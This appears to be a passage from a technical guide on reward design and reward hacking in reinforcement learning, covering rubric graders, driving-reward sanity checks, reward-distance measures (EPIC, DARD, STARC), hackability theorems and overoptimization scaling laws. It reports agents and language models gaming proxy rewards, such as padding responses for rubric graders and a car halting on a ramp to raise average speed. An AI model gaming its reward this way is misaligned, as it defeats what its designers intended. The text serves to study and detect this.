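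The criteria remained flawed even with a better grader. When the panel judged by the criteria, it preferred the responses of the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model's on 85.8 percent of questions, but it preferred the original's on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without the criteria. The trained model's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

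Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting explains this. About 90 percent of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, so adding material usually raised the score and rarely lowered it. They didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, and they ran each setting only once. The judges were language models, although they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agreed with one another.

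Researchers are studying several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the criteria at each step so the model can't tailor its responses to a fixed list, but this can't add a penalty that the list lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to fix the criteria before training begins. To study graders' mistakes, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a grader and observe when a model starts to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

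### The dispute over simple rewards

Some researchers think simple rewards are enough. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. They imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognize pebbles, learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Nobody has to specify a reward for each ability, because a rich environment makes all of them useful. XLand gives this view some support, since rewards of 0 and 1 produced skills that carried over to new games.

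Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, answer that an agent can become capable this way without becoming safe. The pebble reward gives the agent a reason to persuade people but no reason to be honest with them. They argue for giving agents several separate objectives instead of a single number. With a separate safety objective, an agent can be designed so that collecting more pebbles doesn't make up for causing more harm. A single weighted sum generally can't guarantee this. But somebody still has to write the safety objective, and it can be wrong in the same ways as any other reward.

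In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect the next generation of agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with *grounded* rewards that measure what actually happened. An agent that helps someone get fit might earn reward based on the person's heart rate, sleep and step count. Their best argument is that an expert who scores a plan in advance can only reward ideas that the expert already recognizes as good. A measured result can reward a better idea that no expert would have approved, as game results did for AlphaZero.

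They also propose using the user's feedback to adjust which signals count, in case the wrong measurement was chosen. A small amount of human guidance could then correct a large amount of independent learning. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton think that such agents could also notice unintended consequences and adapt, and that slow real-world processes such as medical trials would limit how fast things could go wrong.

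Critics reply that this restates the difficulty without solving it, as in the Alignment Forum post *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. *Experience Is More Than Reward* asks which observations should become rewards, and which should take priority when two conflict. The fitness agent could raise the step count by encouraging someone to walk on an injured ankle. If the user's satisfaction adjusts the reward, the agent also gains from keeping the user satisfied, whether or not the ankle heals.

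Software tests are a useful case for this dispute because they are already grounded. They run the program and measure what it does, without an expert's opinion. The function with the stored answers still passes them, so grounding removes the judge's mistakes but not the gap between the measurement and the goal. Silver and Sutton have a stronger case on feedback, since checking a quarter of the accepted responses in the digit experiment recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. But those checks were always right, and a user who can't tell whether a program works, or whether an ankle is healing, can't provide the same correction.

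## Checking a reward function before training

Training an agent is a slow way to test a reward function, and the result can be hard to interpret because poor performance may come from either the reward or the learning algorithm. Designers can find many reward faults without any training. Some checks take only a few minutes of arithmetic, while others require people to rank examples of behaviour. The most demanding checks compare the reward with one the designer already trusts.

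### Eight sanity checks

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight checks and applied them to 19 published papers on training simulated or real cars by reinforcement learning. They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers.

| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive instead of for the outcome, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
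| Preference order | Two trajectories that people and the reward rank differently | 7 of 9 rewards failed |
| Acceptable risk | A gamble that the reward favours and people would refuse | All 9 rewards failed |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained agent that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about and the reward omits, such as passengers' comfort | No count |
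| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial and error | Weights tuned until one algorithm did well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, time step or rule for ending an attempt | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Failing any of the other four is only a warning. For example, Sophy's collision penalties overlapped on purpose. Tuning by trial and error is a warning because it can fit a reward to one algorithm, as Booth and colleagues later found.

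The shaping in the 13 papers included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking and steering straight. Such shaping can do harm. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it could change the best policy, which potential-based shaping would not have changed. Only one discussed the harm, reporting that its cars took poor lines around a racetrack, partly because the reward kept them in the middle. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping is subjective when a paper doesn't discuss it.

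### Ranking a crash against staying parked

A designer can pick two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way, add up the rewards for each, and check whether the preferred one has the higher total. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. They assumed that anyone responsible for the car would rather leave it parked.

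One of the rewards came with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers also used. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for a total wreck and 2 for being entirely in the wrong lane. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, swerves into the other lane and crashes at the halfway point earns

500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501 points.

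The parked car receives a reward of 0. The crash itself subtracts only as much reward as the car gets for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre, so this reward function has practically no collision penalty.

Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison scored the crash higher. Knox and colleagues had to estimate some speeds and distances, and they assumed a 1 km route where a paper gave no length. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting wouldn't fix the CARLA reward, because the points for distance come before the crash and so are discounted less than the penalty.

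The same check works on policies. Suppose the reward is the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5 per trip, and so does one that completes half of its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service, so a reward for progress alone misses something that matters to passengers.

### How much risk the reward accepts

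Two of the nine rewards preferred the parked car to the crash, but a real choice is rarely between staying parked and a certain crash. A driver who sets out accepts some chance of crashing. To find how much risk a reward accepts, Knox and colleagues look for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return G:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

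Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

One of the two remaining rewards was for turning at an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points per step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. A successful turn takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. Therefore

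p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.83.

This reward favours attempting the turn even if the car crashes about one time in six. At that rate (p = 0.83), the car completes about five turns for every crash and drives half of the turn in which it crashes. The turn is about 20 metres long, so the car covers only 0.11 km per collision.

The strictest of the nine rewards accepted one collision every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States drives about 2,000 times as far between collisions. They based the estimate on crash statistics for that age group and a study that found alcohol increased the risk 37-fold. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be about 2,000 times too high for these drivers to crash as often as the reward accepts.

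A designer can also use the formula to set a penalty. For the CARLA reward to require 2,000 km between collisions on 1 km trips, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 2 million points. Few people would guess a number that large, because it is hard to tell from a single crash how many successful trips the penalty has to outweigh. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, partly because governments have put prices on some of these risks. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million.

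Such a large penalty may teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues take this problem seriously but don't think it justifies a lenient reward, because how bad a crash is doesn't depend on how well the agent drives. They propose starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually until it reaches its true value.

The survey shows that faulty rewards were common in published research, but not that anyone would have put these cars on a road. Most of the agents drove only in simulators, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. The researchers also usually judged their agents by other measures, such as how often they reached the destination. Still, a reader who took one of these rewards as a definition of good driving would be badly misled.

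### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

One reversed pair shows that a reward is wrong, but not how wrong it is or which of two flawed rewards is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison into a score, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. Someone who knows the task ranks a set of trajectories, and the designer calculates the return of each one. The coefficient is

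σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that are tied only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means that every pair is reversed.

In the practice race, the designers' first choice is for the agent to race straight to the finish. Their second is for it to do ten laps and then finish, and their last is for it to circle the bay for the whole attempt. Five possible rewards give these behaviors the following scores, without discounting.

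| Reward | Race straight | Ten laps, then the course | Twenty laps | P | Q | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score, bonus of 50 | 130 | 430 | 600 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Game score, bonus of 300 | 380 | 680 | 600 | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |
| Game score, bonus of 1,000,000 | 1,000,080 | 1,000,380 | 600 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| −1 per step | −100 | −200 | −200 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 for finishing, −0.001 per step | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

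Raising the bonus improves the score, but never above 1/3, because ten laps always add 300 points. The maze rule of −1 per step doesn't reverse any pair, but it gives the same total reward to a boat that finishes at step 200 and one that never finishes. This tie lowers the rule's score to 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. A small reward for finishing breaks the tie.

The designers didn't need to know the true reward to calculate any of these scores. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. Their proof covers tasks that never end, so in a race with a finish, the designers would also have to set the potential to 0 at the end of every attempt.

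The coefficient counts every reversed pair equally, however dangerous the mistake. Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, a gamble with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash, returns 4 on average. The gamble therefore ranks above staying parked under this reward, but most people would rank it below. The other five pairs match human preferences, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. That score might look acceptable, even though the reversed pair means the car would accept a 10 percent chance of crashing rather than stay parked. A designer should therefore read the list of reversed pairs as well as the score.

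The score also depends on which trajectories people rank. Suppose the designers of the practice race had compared only a boat that finishes with one that runs aground after four targets. The game score ranks them correctly, with 130 and 40 points, so it would get a perfect 1, and the designers would not learn about the bay. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking clearly different kinds of trajectories, which can be collected, for example, from agents partly trained with different rewards. In the Hungry-Thirsty task, scores from 12 such trajectories correlated strongly with scores from 1,200, though a larger task would probably need more than 12.

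### Two studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues first tested the coefficient with 11 people who had studied or worked in reinforcement learning. Participants chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, trying to match an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each person did this with the rewards alone, with the coefficient added, and with the coefficient and a plot of the rankings.

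| Information given | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Reported workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

With the rewards alone, 55 percent of the participants did no better than guessing. Most participants preferred having the plot, and one said it showed which trajectories the reward had ranked wrongly. Participants also chose faster on average with the coefficient, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

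In this study, the researchers generated the expert's ranking from the task's own measure of success instead of asking a person. The ranking therefore contained no human mistakes, and the recorded times didn't include the work of ranking. The study shows that a correct ranking becomes more useful when someone reduces it to a score, but it doesn't show that designers can easily obtain one.

In the second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners themselves adjusted the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. Each time participants changed the weights, they saw the new returns for each pair. Six of them also saw the coefficient.

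Agents trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The two groups averaged 44 and 50 adjustments, so the coefficient saved little work, although the people who had it reported a workload about 30 percent lower.

The difference in landings was barely statistically significant, and the groups were very small. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. One perfect reward and four useless ones would give a group of five an average of 20 percent with a standard error of 20. One more good reward in that group could have removed much of the difference. Lunar Lander's default reward landed the craft every time, so even the people with the coefficient fell well short of what the eight terms could achieve.

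### Fitting a reward to the rankings

Since adjusting weights by hand took so long, Muslimani and colleagues also had a program search for the reward with the highest coefficient. The coefficient changes in jumps when two trajectories swap places, which gives a training algorithm nothing to follow between jumps. They therefore replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC, the average over all pairs of

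y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if people preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The tanh function rises from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes the rise steeper. As α grows, the average approaches the coefficient for pairs without ties.

Soft-TAC gives little weight to human choices that strongly contradict the model, while the standard method for learning from comparisons gives them a lot. Suppose the model scores the rejected trajectory 3 points higher than the chosen one. The standard loss has a gradient of 0.95, close to its maximum of 1, so the pair has a large effect on the model. With α = 1, Soft-TAC has a gradient of 0.01, so the pair has almost no effect. This is useful if the person clicked on the wrong clip, but it can leave a serious error in place if the model is wrong.

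Muslimani and colleagues compared the two methods in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. To teach fast driving, they labelled 1,429 pairs of drives by lap time and learned only the weight on progress along the track, leaving the rest of the reward unchanged.

| Reward | Weight on progress | Lap time | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Standard comparison method | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
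| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

With the standard method, a few pairs that no weight could explain counteracted the rest and kept the weight low. Soft-TAC ignored those pairs. The researchers then used 118 comparisons to learn weights for overtaking and collisions that would produce aggressive and timid styles. The aggressive agents attempted more overtakes, finished in better positions, and had more collisions than the timid ones, but they did not finish in significantly better positions than agents trained with the default reward.

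The racing results rest on six training runs per method, and the comparisons came from lap times and measures of driving style, not people's opinions. In tasks with human judgments, Soft-TAC did about as well as the standard method or somewhat better. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward, agents scored about 1,000 with either method's learned reward and 2,540 with the true reward.

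### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer who already has a trusted reward can compare a new one with it directly. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance for this called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It ignores harmless rescaling and potential-based shaping, which would count as differences if the designer simply subtracted one reward from the other.

EPIC first removes any shaping. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

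R(s, a, s′) + mean[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. To see why this works, suppose shaping raises the potential of s′ by 5. The reward for moving there rises by 5γ, but every move out of s′ loses 5. The first term in the brackets includes those moves, multiplied by γ, so it falls by 5γ and cancels the increase. Any remaining effects on the averages also cancel.

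EPIC then draws a sample of moves from a *coverage distribution*, which the designer chooses, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward has no effect. Finally, EPIC converts the correlation to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Suppose an agent can move between three states, and each reward function depends only on the state the agent enters. The adjustment then just subtracts the average reward, which is 1 for both functions.

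| State entered | Reward A | A adjusted | Reward B | B adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the coverage is uniform, the correlation is

ρ = (1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) + (−1) × 0) / (√2 × √2) = 0.5,

and the distance is √(0.5/2) = 0.5. Yet both rewards send the agent to the first state, so someone who trained an agent on each and watched them would see no difference. The difference matters if the first state later becomes unreachable. An agent trained on B would then go to the third state, which is the worst one according to A. Gleave and colleagues use a similar case to argue that watching trained agents can make a wrong reward look right.

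### What a small distance guarantees

*Regret* is the amount of true reward lost by optimizing another reward instead. Gleave and colleagues proved that if A is the true reward and an agent follows the best policy for B, then

regret ≤ 16K × ‖A‖ × D / (1 − γ).

‖A‖ measures the overall size of the rewards. K depends on how well the sample covers the moves that the best policies make, and grows when those moves are rare. The regret approaches 0 as D does. The bound holds even in environments where nobody has trained an agent, as long as the sample includes the moves that matter there.

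At larger distances, the bound is very loose. In the three-state example, suppose the agent can move from any state to any state, the nine possible moves are equally common in the sample, and γ = 0.9. K is then 9 and the bound is more than 900, although no policy could lose more than 20 points. A designer can therefore use moderate distances to rank rewards, but not to bound the loss.

Gleave and colleagues tested the ranking in a maze. They compared several rewards with the true one, using either random moves or a mix of random and expert moves. They then trained agents on each reward and measured the agents' returns under the true reward.

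| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, mixed moves | True return | True return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
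| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance corresponded to a good return, even after the researchers moved the wall. They designed Mirage to defeat the method. It matches the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random moves rarely reached that spot, so Mirage appeared to be the best of the alternatives. Adding an expert's moves extended the sample to the area behind the wall and revealed the difference.

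The three-state example has the same weakness. If the sample never includes the third state, A gives the other two states 2 and 1 while B gives them 2 and 0, so the correlation is 1 and the distance falls to 0. People ranking trajectories can likewise miss the bay in the practice race if none of the trajectories they see includes it.

Outside a benchmark, designers rarely have a true reward to compare against. Gleave and colleagues suggest carefully training a stand-in on a large set of human judgments, or comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the rewards are learned from the same judges. For example, if a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object and the judges were fooled, every reward model could learn the same mistake.

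### Removing impossible moves

EPIC pairs states at random, so it computes rewards for moves that can't happen. A hand-written reward function may still give sensible values for these moves, but a learned one has had no examples of them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The learned reward for that move would be arbitrary, yet it would still affect the EPIC distance.

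Their distance, DARD, replaces most random pairs with moves predicted by a model of the environment, so when it averages the rewards for leaving a state, it uses only states the agent could reach next. One term still combines states that may not follow each other, but these pairs are much closer to real moves than EPIC's random pairs. In two simulated tasks, one with several moving agents and one with a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC did.

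EPIC includes impossible moves because they might become possible in another environment. DARD lacks this protection and assumes the environment will work the same way after training. That assumption is reasonable for a robot arm, since physics won't change, but less so for a game whose designers may add a shortcut.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) found further problems with the EPIC and DARD distances. Suppose a current carries a boat into the left or right channel with equal probability. A reward of 4 for the left and 0 for the right has the same average as a reward of 2 for each. Since the boat can't choose the channel, the two rewards rank every policy the same way, but EPIC can give them a positive distance. DARD can also be positive for equivalent rewards, because impossible moves still affect one of its terms.

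EPIC's bound also depends on the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same total. If the best and worst policies are 1 point apart, a policy that falls 0.9 points short of the best is nearly as bad as the worst. Skalse and colleagues therefore measure regret as a share of that gap.

STARC is a family of distances that fixes these problems. One version starts with V(s), the discounted total reward that a fixed policy, such as acting at random, would earn from state s. It replaces the reward for each action with the average, over the states that could follow, of

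R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′).

This removes shaping and treats the two rewards for the boat in the current as the same. STARC then scales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them. The distance is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, and that a large distance guarantees a large regret for some pair of policies. Gleave and colleagues had shown that no distance could provide the second guarantee in every environment. For example, if each action leads to a random state, all policies earn the same and no reward can cause regret. STARC avoids this problem by measuring the distance for a particular environment.

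In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distances had these correlations with regret.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC | 0.856 |

The improvement is useful but moderate, and the proofs cover only environments with a finite number of states and actions. In Reacher, a simulated arm with continuous movement, the researchers had to use samples to estimate the distance between rewards. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of it, when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked the test rewards correctly, from the shaped version to the exact opposite of the original reward, at 1.71. A designer could use these estimates to choose between rewards, but not to decide that one is safe. STARC also still needs a trusted reward for comparison.

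### Low test error and high regret

When people have no trusted reward to compare against, they usually test a learned reward on judgments they kept out of its training. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however small, the learned reward may still produce a policy with high regret. This happens mainly because training changes the agent's behaviour, so the agent meets situations that were rare in the test.

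Suppose the true reward in the practice race is the maze rule, −1 per step. A learned reward is correct for every step on the course but gives +1 for each step in the bay, an error of 2. If only 1 percent of the steps in the test come from the bay, the average error is 0.02 per step, and the learned reward looks nearly perfect. Yet it gives twenty laps a return of 200 and racing straight a return of −100, so an agent trained on it would circle the bay for the whole attempt.

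A low enough average test error would rule this out. For twenty laps to beat racing straight, the learned reward has to overrate steps in the bay by more than 0.5 on average. If those steps make up 1 percent of the test, they add more than 0.005 to the average error, so an error below 0.005 rules out this plan. If they make up 0.1 percent, the limit falls to 0.0005. To calculate the limit, the designers need to know that the bay matters and how often it appears in the test.

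Experiments have produced the same failure. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that learned rewards can fail when reused to train new agents from scratch, as Ibarz and colleagues had seen on Atari. In the maze that Gleave and colleagues used, two rewards were learned from demonstrations. The agents trained alongside them earned −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best possible, but new agents trained on the finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were accurate enough along the paths that the original agents took, but the new agents started with different behaviour and ran into the errors.

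## Checking for reward hacking during and after training

A check before training, such as a ranking of trajectories or an EPIC distance, covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to include. During training, the agent tries far more behaviour than a designer could list and moves towards whatever scores highest. Designers therefore have to keep checking once training starts, and a theorem suggests that almost no proxy reward is safe enough for them to skip this.

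### Almost every proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. If J₁ belongs to the proxy and J₂ to the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. They proved that when an agent may use any policy, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

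Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms | 2 | 3 |
| Clean all three with probability 0.4, otherwise nothing | 0.8 | 1.2 |

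A robot that switches from the last policy to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy return from 0.8 to 1, while its true return falls from 1.2 to 1.

Cleaning only the attic is as good as cleaning everything half the time by the proxy, but a third of the time by the true reward. Cleaning everything with any probability between a third and a half is therefore worse than cleaning only the attic by the proxy and better by the true reward. In general, two rewards can avoid such reversals only if they agree on how far each policy lies between the worst and the best, and then they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues needed a more technical proof for agents that can't toss a coin at the start and remember the result.

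Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies can help. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms to clean, it has eight policies, and the proxy never reverses the order of any two. A proxy that counts only the attic still fails, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list with real differences between the policies, some safe proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. But restricting the agent to policies that score well on the proxy, or to policies that are almost free of randomness, doesn't help. Each of these sets still contains some policy along with every slight variation of it, so the theorem still applies.

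The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to lead to a reversal or how much true reward would be lost. In the table the loss is only 0.2 points. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, partly because it counts excellent behaviour that the agent will never find. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters if the proxy undervalues doing so. They worry more about simple, good behaviour with a low proxy return. An agent may learn it early, which leads the designers to trust the proxy, and then abandon it as training continues. For example, a boat might first learn to race straight, then stop racing once it discovers the bay.

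### More capable agents, same reward

Pan and colleagues tested how often this happens as agents improve. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars on a highway, setting pandemic restrictions for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward.

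| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | True reward in larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too lightly | Misweighted | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too lightly | Misweighted | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Sudden fall |
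| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | Misweighted | No fall |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighted | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontological | No fall |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Fall, but not sudden |

In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and never merged, which can raise the average speed. For example, suppose ten highway cars and one ramp car all drive at 20 metres per second when the ramp car merges. If the ramp car stops instead and the other ten speed up to 25, the average rises to 250/11 = 22.7. The average commute gets much longer, however, because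 the passengers on the ramp never arrive.

A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning, because the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. Measuring the correlation between the proxy and the true reward could have helped here, because the correlation was negative. But it was positive in the other tasks where the researchers checked it, and agents hacked the reward in some of those tasks too.

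Training time matters as well as size. The Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight did no harm as networks grew, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Designers should repeat their checks whenever they enlarge an agent or extend its training, even if the reward has not changed.

Stronger agents didn't always do worse in the study. With four of the nine proxies, the true reward didn't fall as networks grew, and in the Riverraid task with the shooting penalty, larger networks survived longer and scored more points. In the insulin task, larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's health risk. They count as worse only because the researchers chose the patient's costs as the true reward.

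### Optimizing a learned reward too hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in reward models for language. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models on the large model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses.

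They then optimized each proxy and recorded how far the language model's behaviour had moved from its starting point. Their measure was the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the simplest method, *best-of-n*, the language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the distance moved, the gold reward follows

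R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R = d(α − β log d).

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 responses. Keeping the best of 60,000 gives d = 3.16 and a gold reward of only 0.66, even though the proxy score is higher. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

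Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise of the same size, and both follow a bell curve. Selecting a response that scores 2 points above average then gains, on average, 1 point of true reward and 1 point of noise. Selecting for higher proxy scores would therefore still increase the true reward, but by less than the scores suggest. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors must be larger or of a different kind among the responses with extreme scores.

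Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold reward, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point, so the sudden failures in Pan's tasks did not reappear. A penalty for moving away from the starting point, which developers often add to prevent reward hacking, had the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

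Some developers train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this training leads to similar overoptimization, and that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits it well.

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

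√min(log M, K).

They proved this for a simplified model in which the agent picks from a list of options with random values. The same form also closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. Once data is the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by a factor of √2, or 41 percent. The designer could then let K double as well. The rule doesn't give the constants, so the designer still has to find the peak by measuring.

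### Recording a second measure

To find the peak, the designer needs a measure of success that training doesn't optimize. Suppose the designers of the practice race train a boat on the original game score and save five versions along the way. They run each version 100 times and record both its score and how many of the 200 steps are left when it finishes, or 0 if it never does. An untrained boat wanders, earns 10 points and doesn't finish.

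| Version | Wander | Race straight | Ten laps, then the course | Twenty laps | Average score | Finished | Average steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 20% | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 88 | 2 | 0 | 124 | 90% | 88 |
| 3 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 250 | 100% | 60 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 468 | 60% | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 600 | 0% | 0 |

The score rises throughout, so if we looked only at the score, training would seem to be going well. The average number of steps left peaks at version 2 and then falls, which is the sign of reward hacking. The choice of measure matters, because the share of boats that finish is still rising at version 3, and we would have detected the problem one version later if we had used that measure instead.

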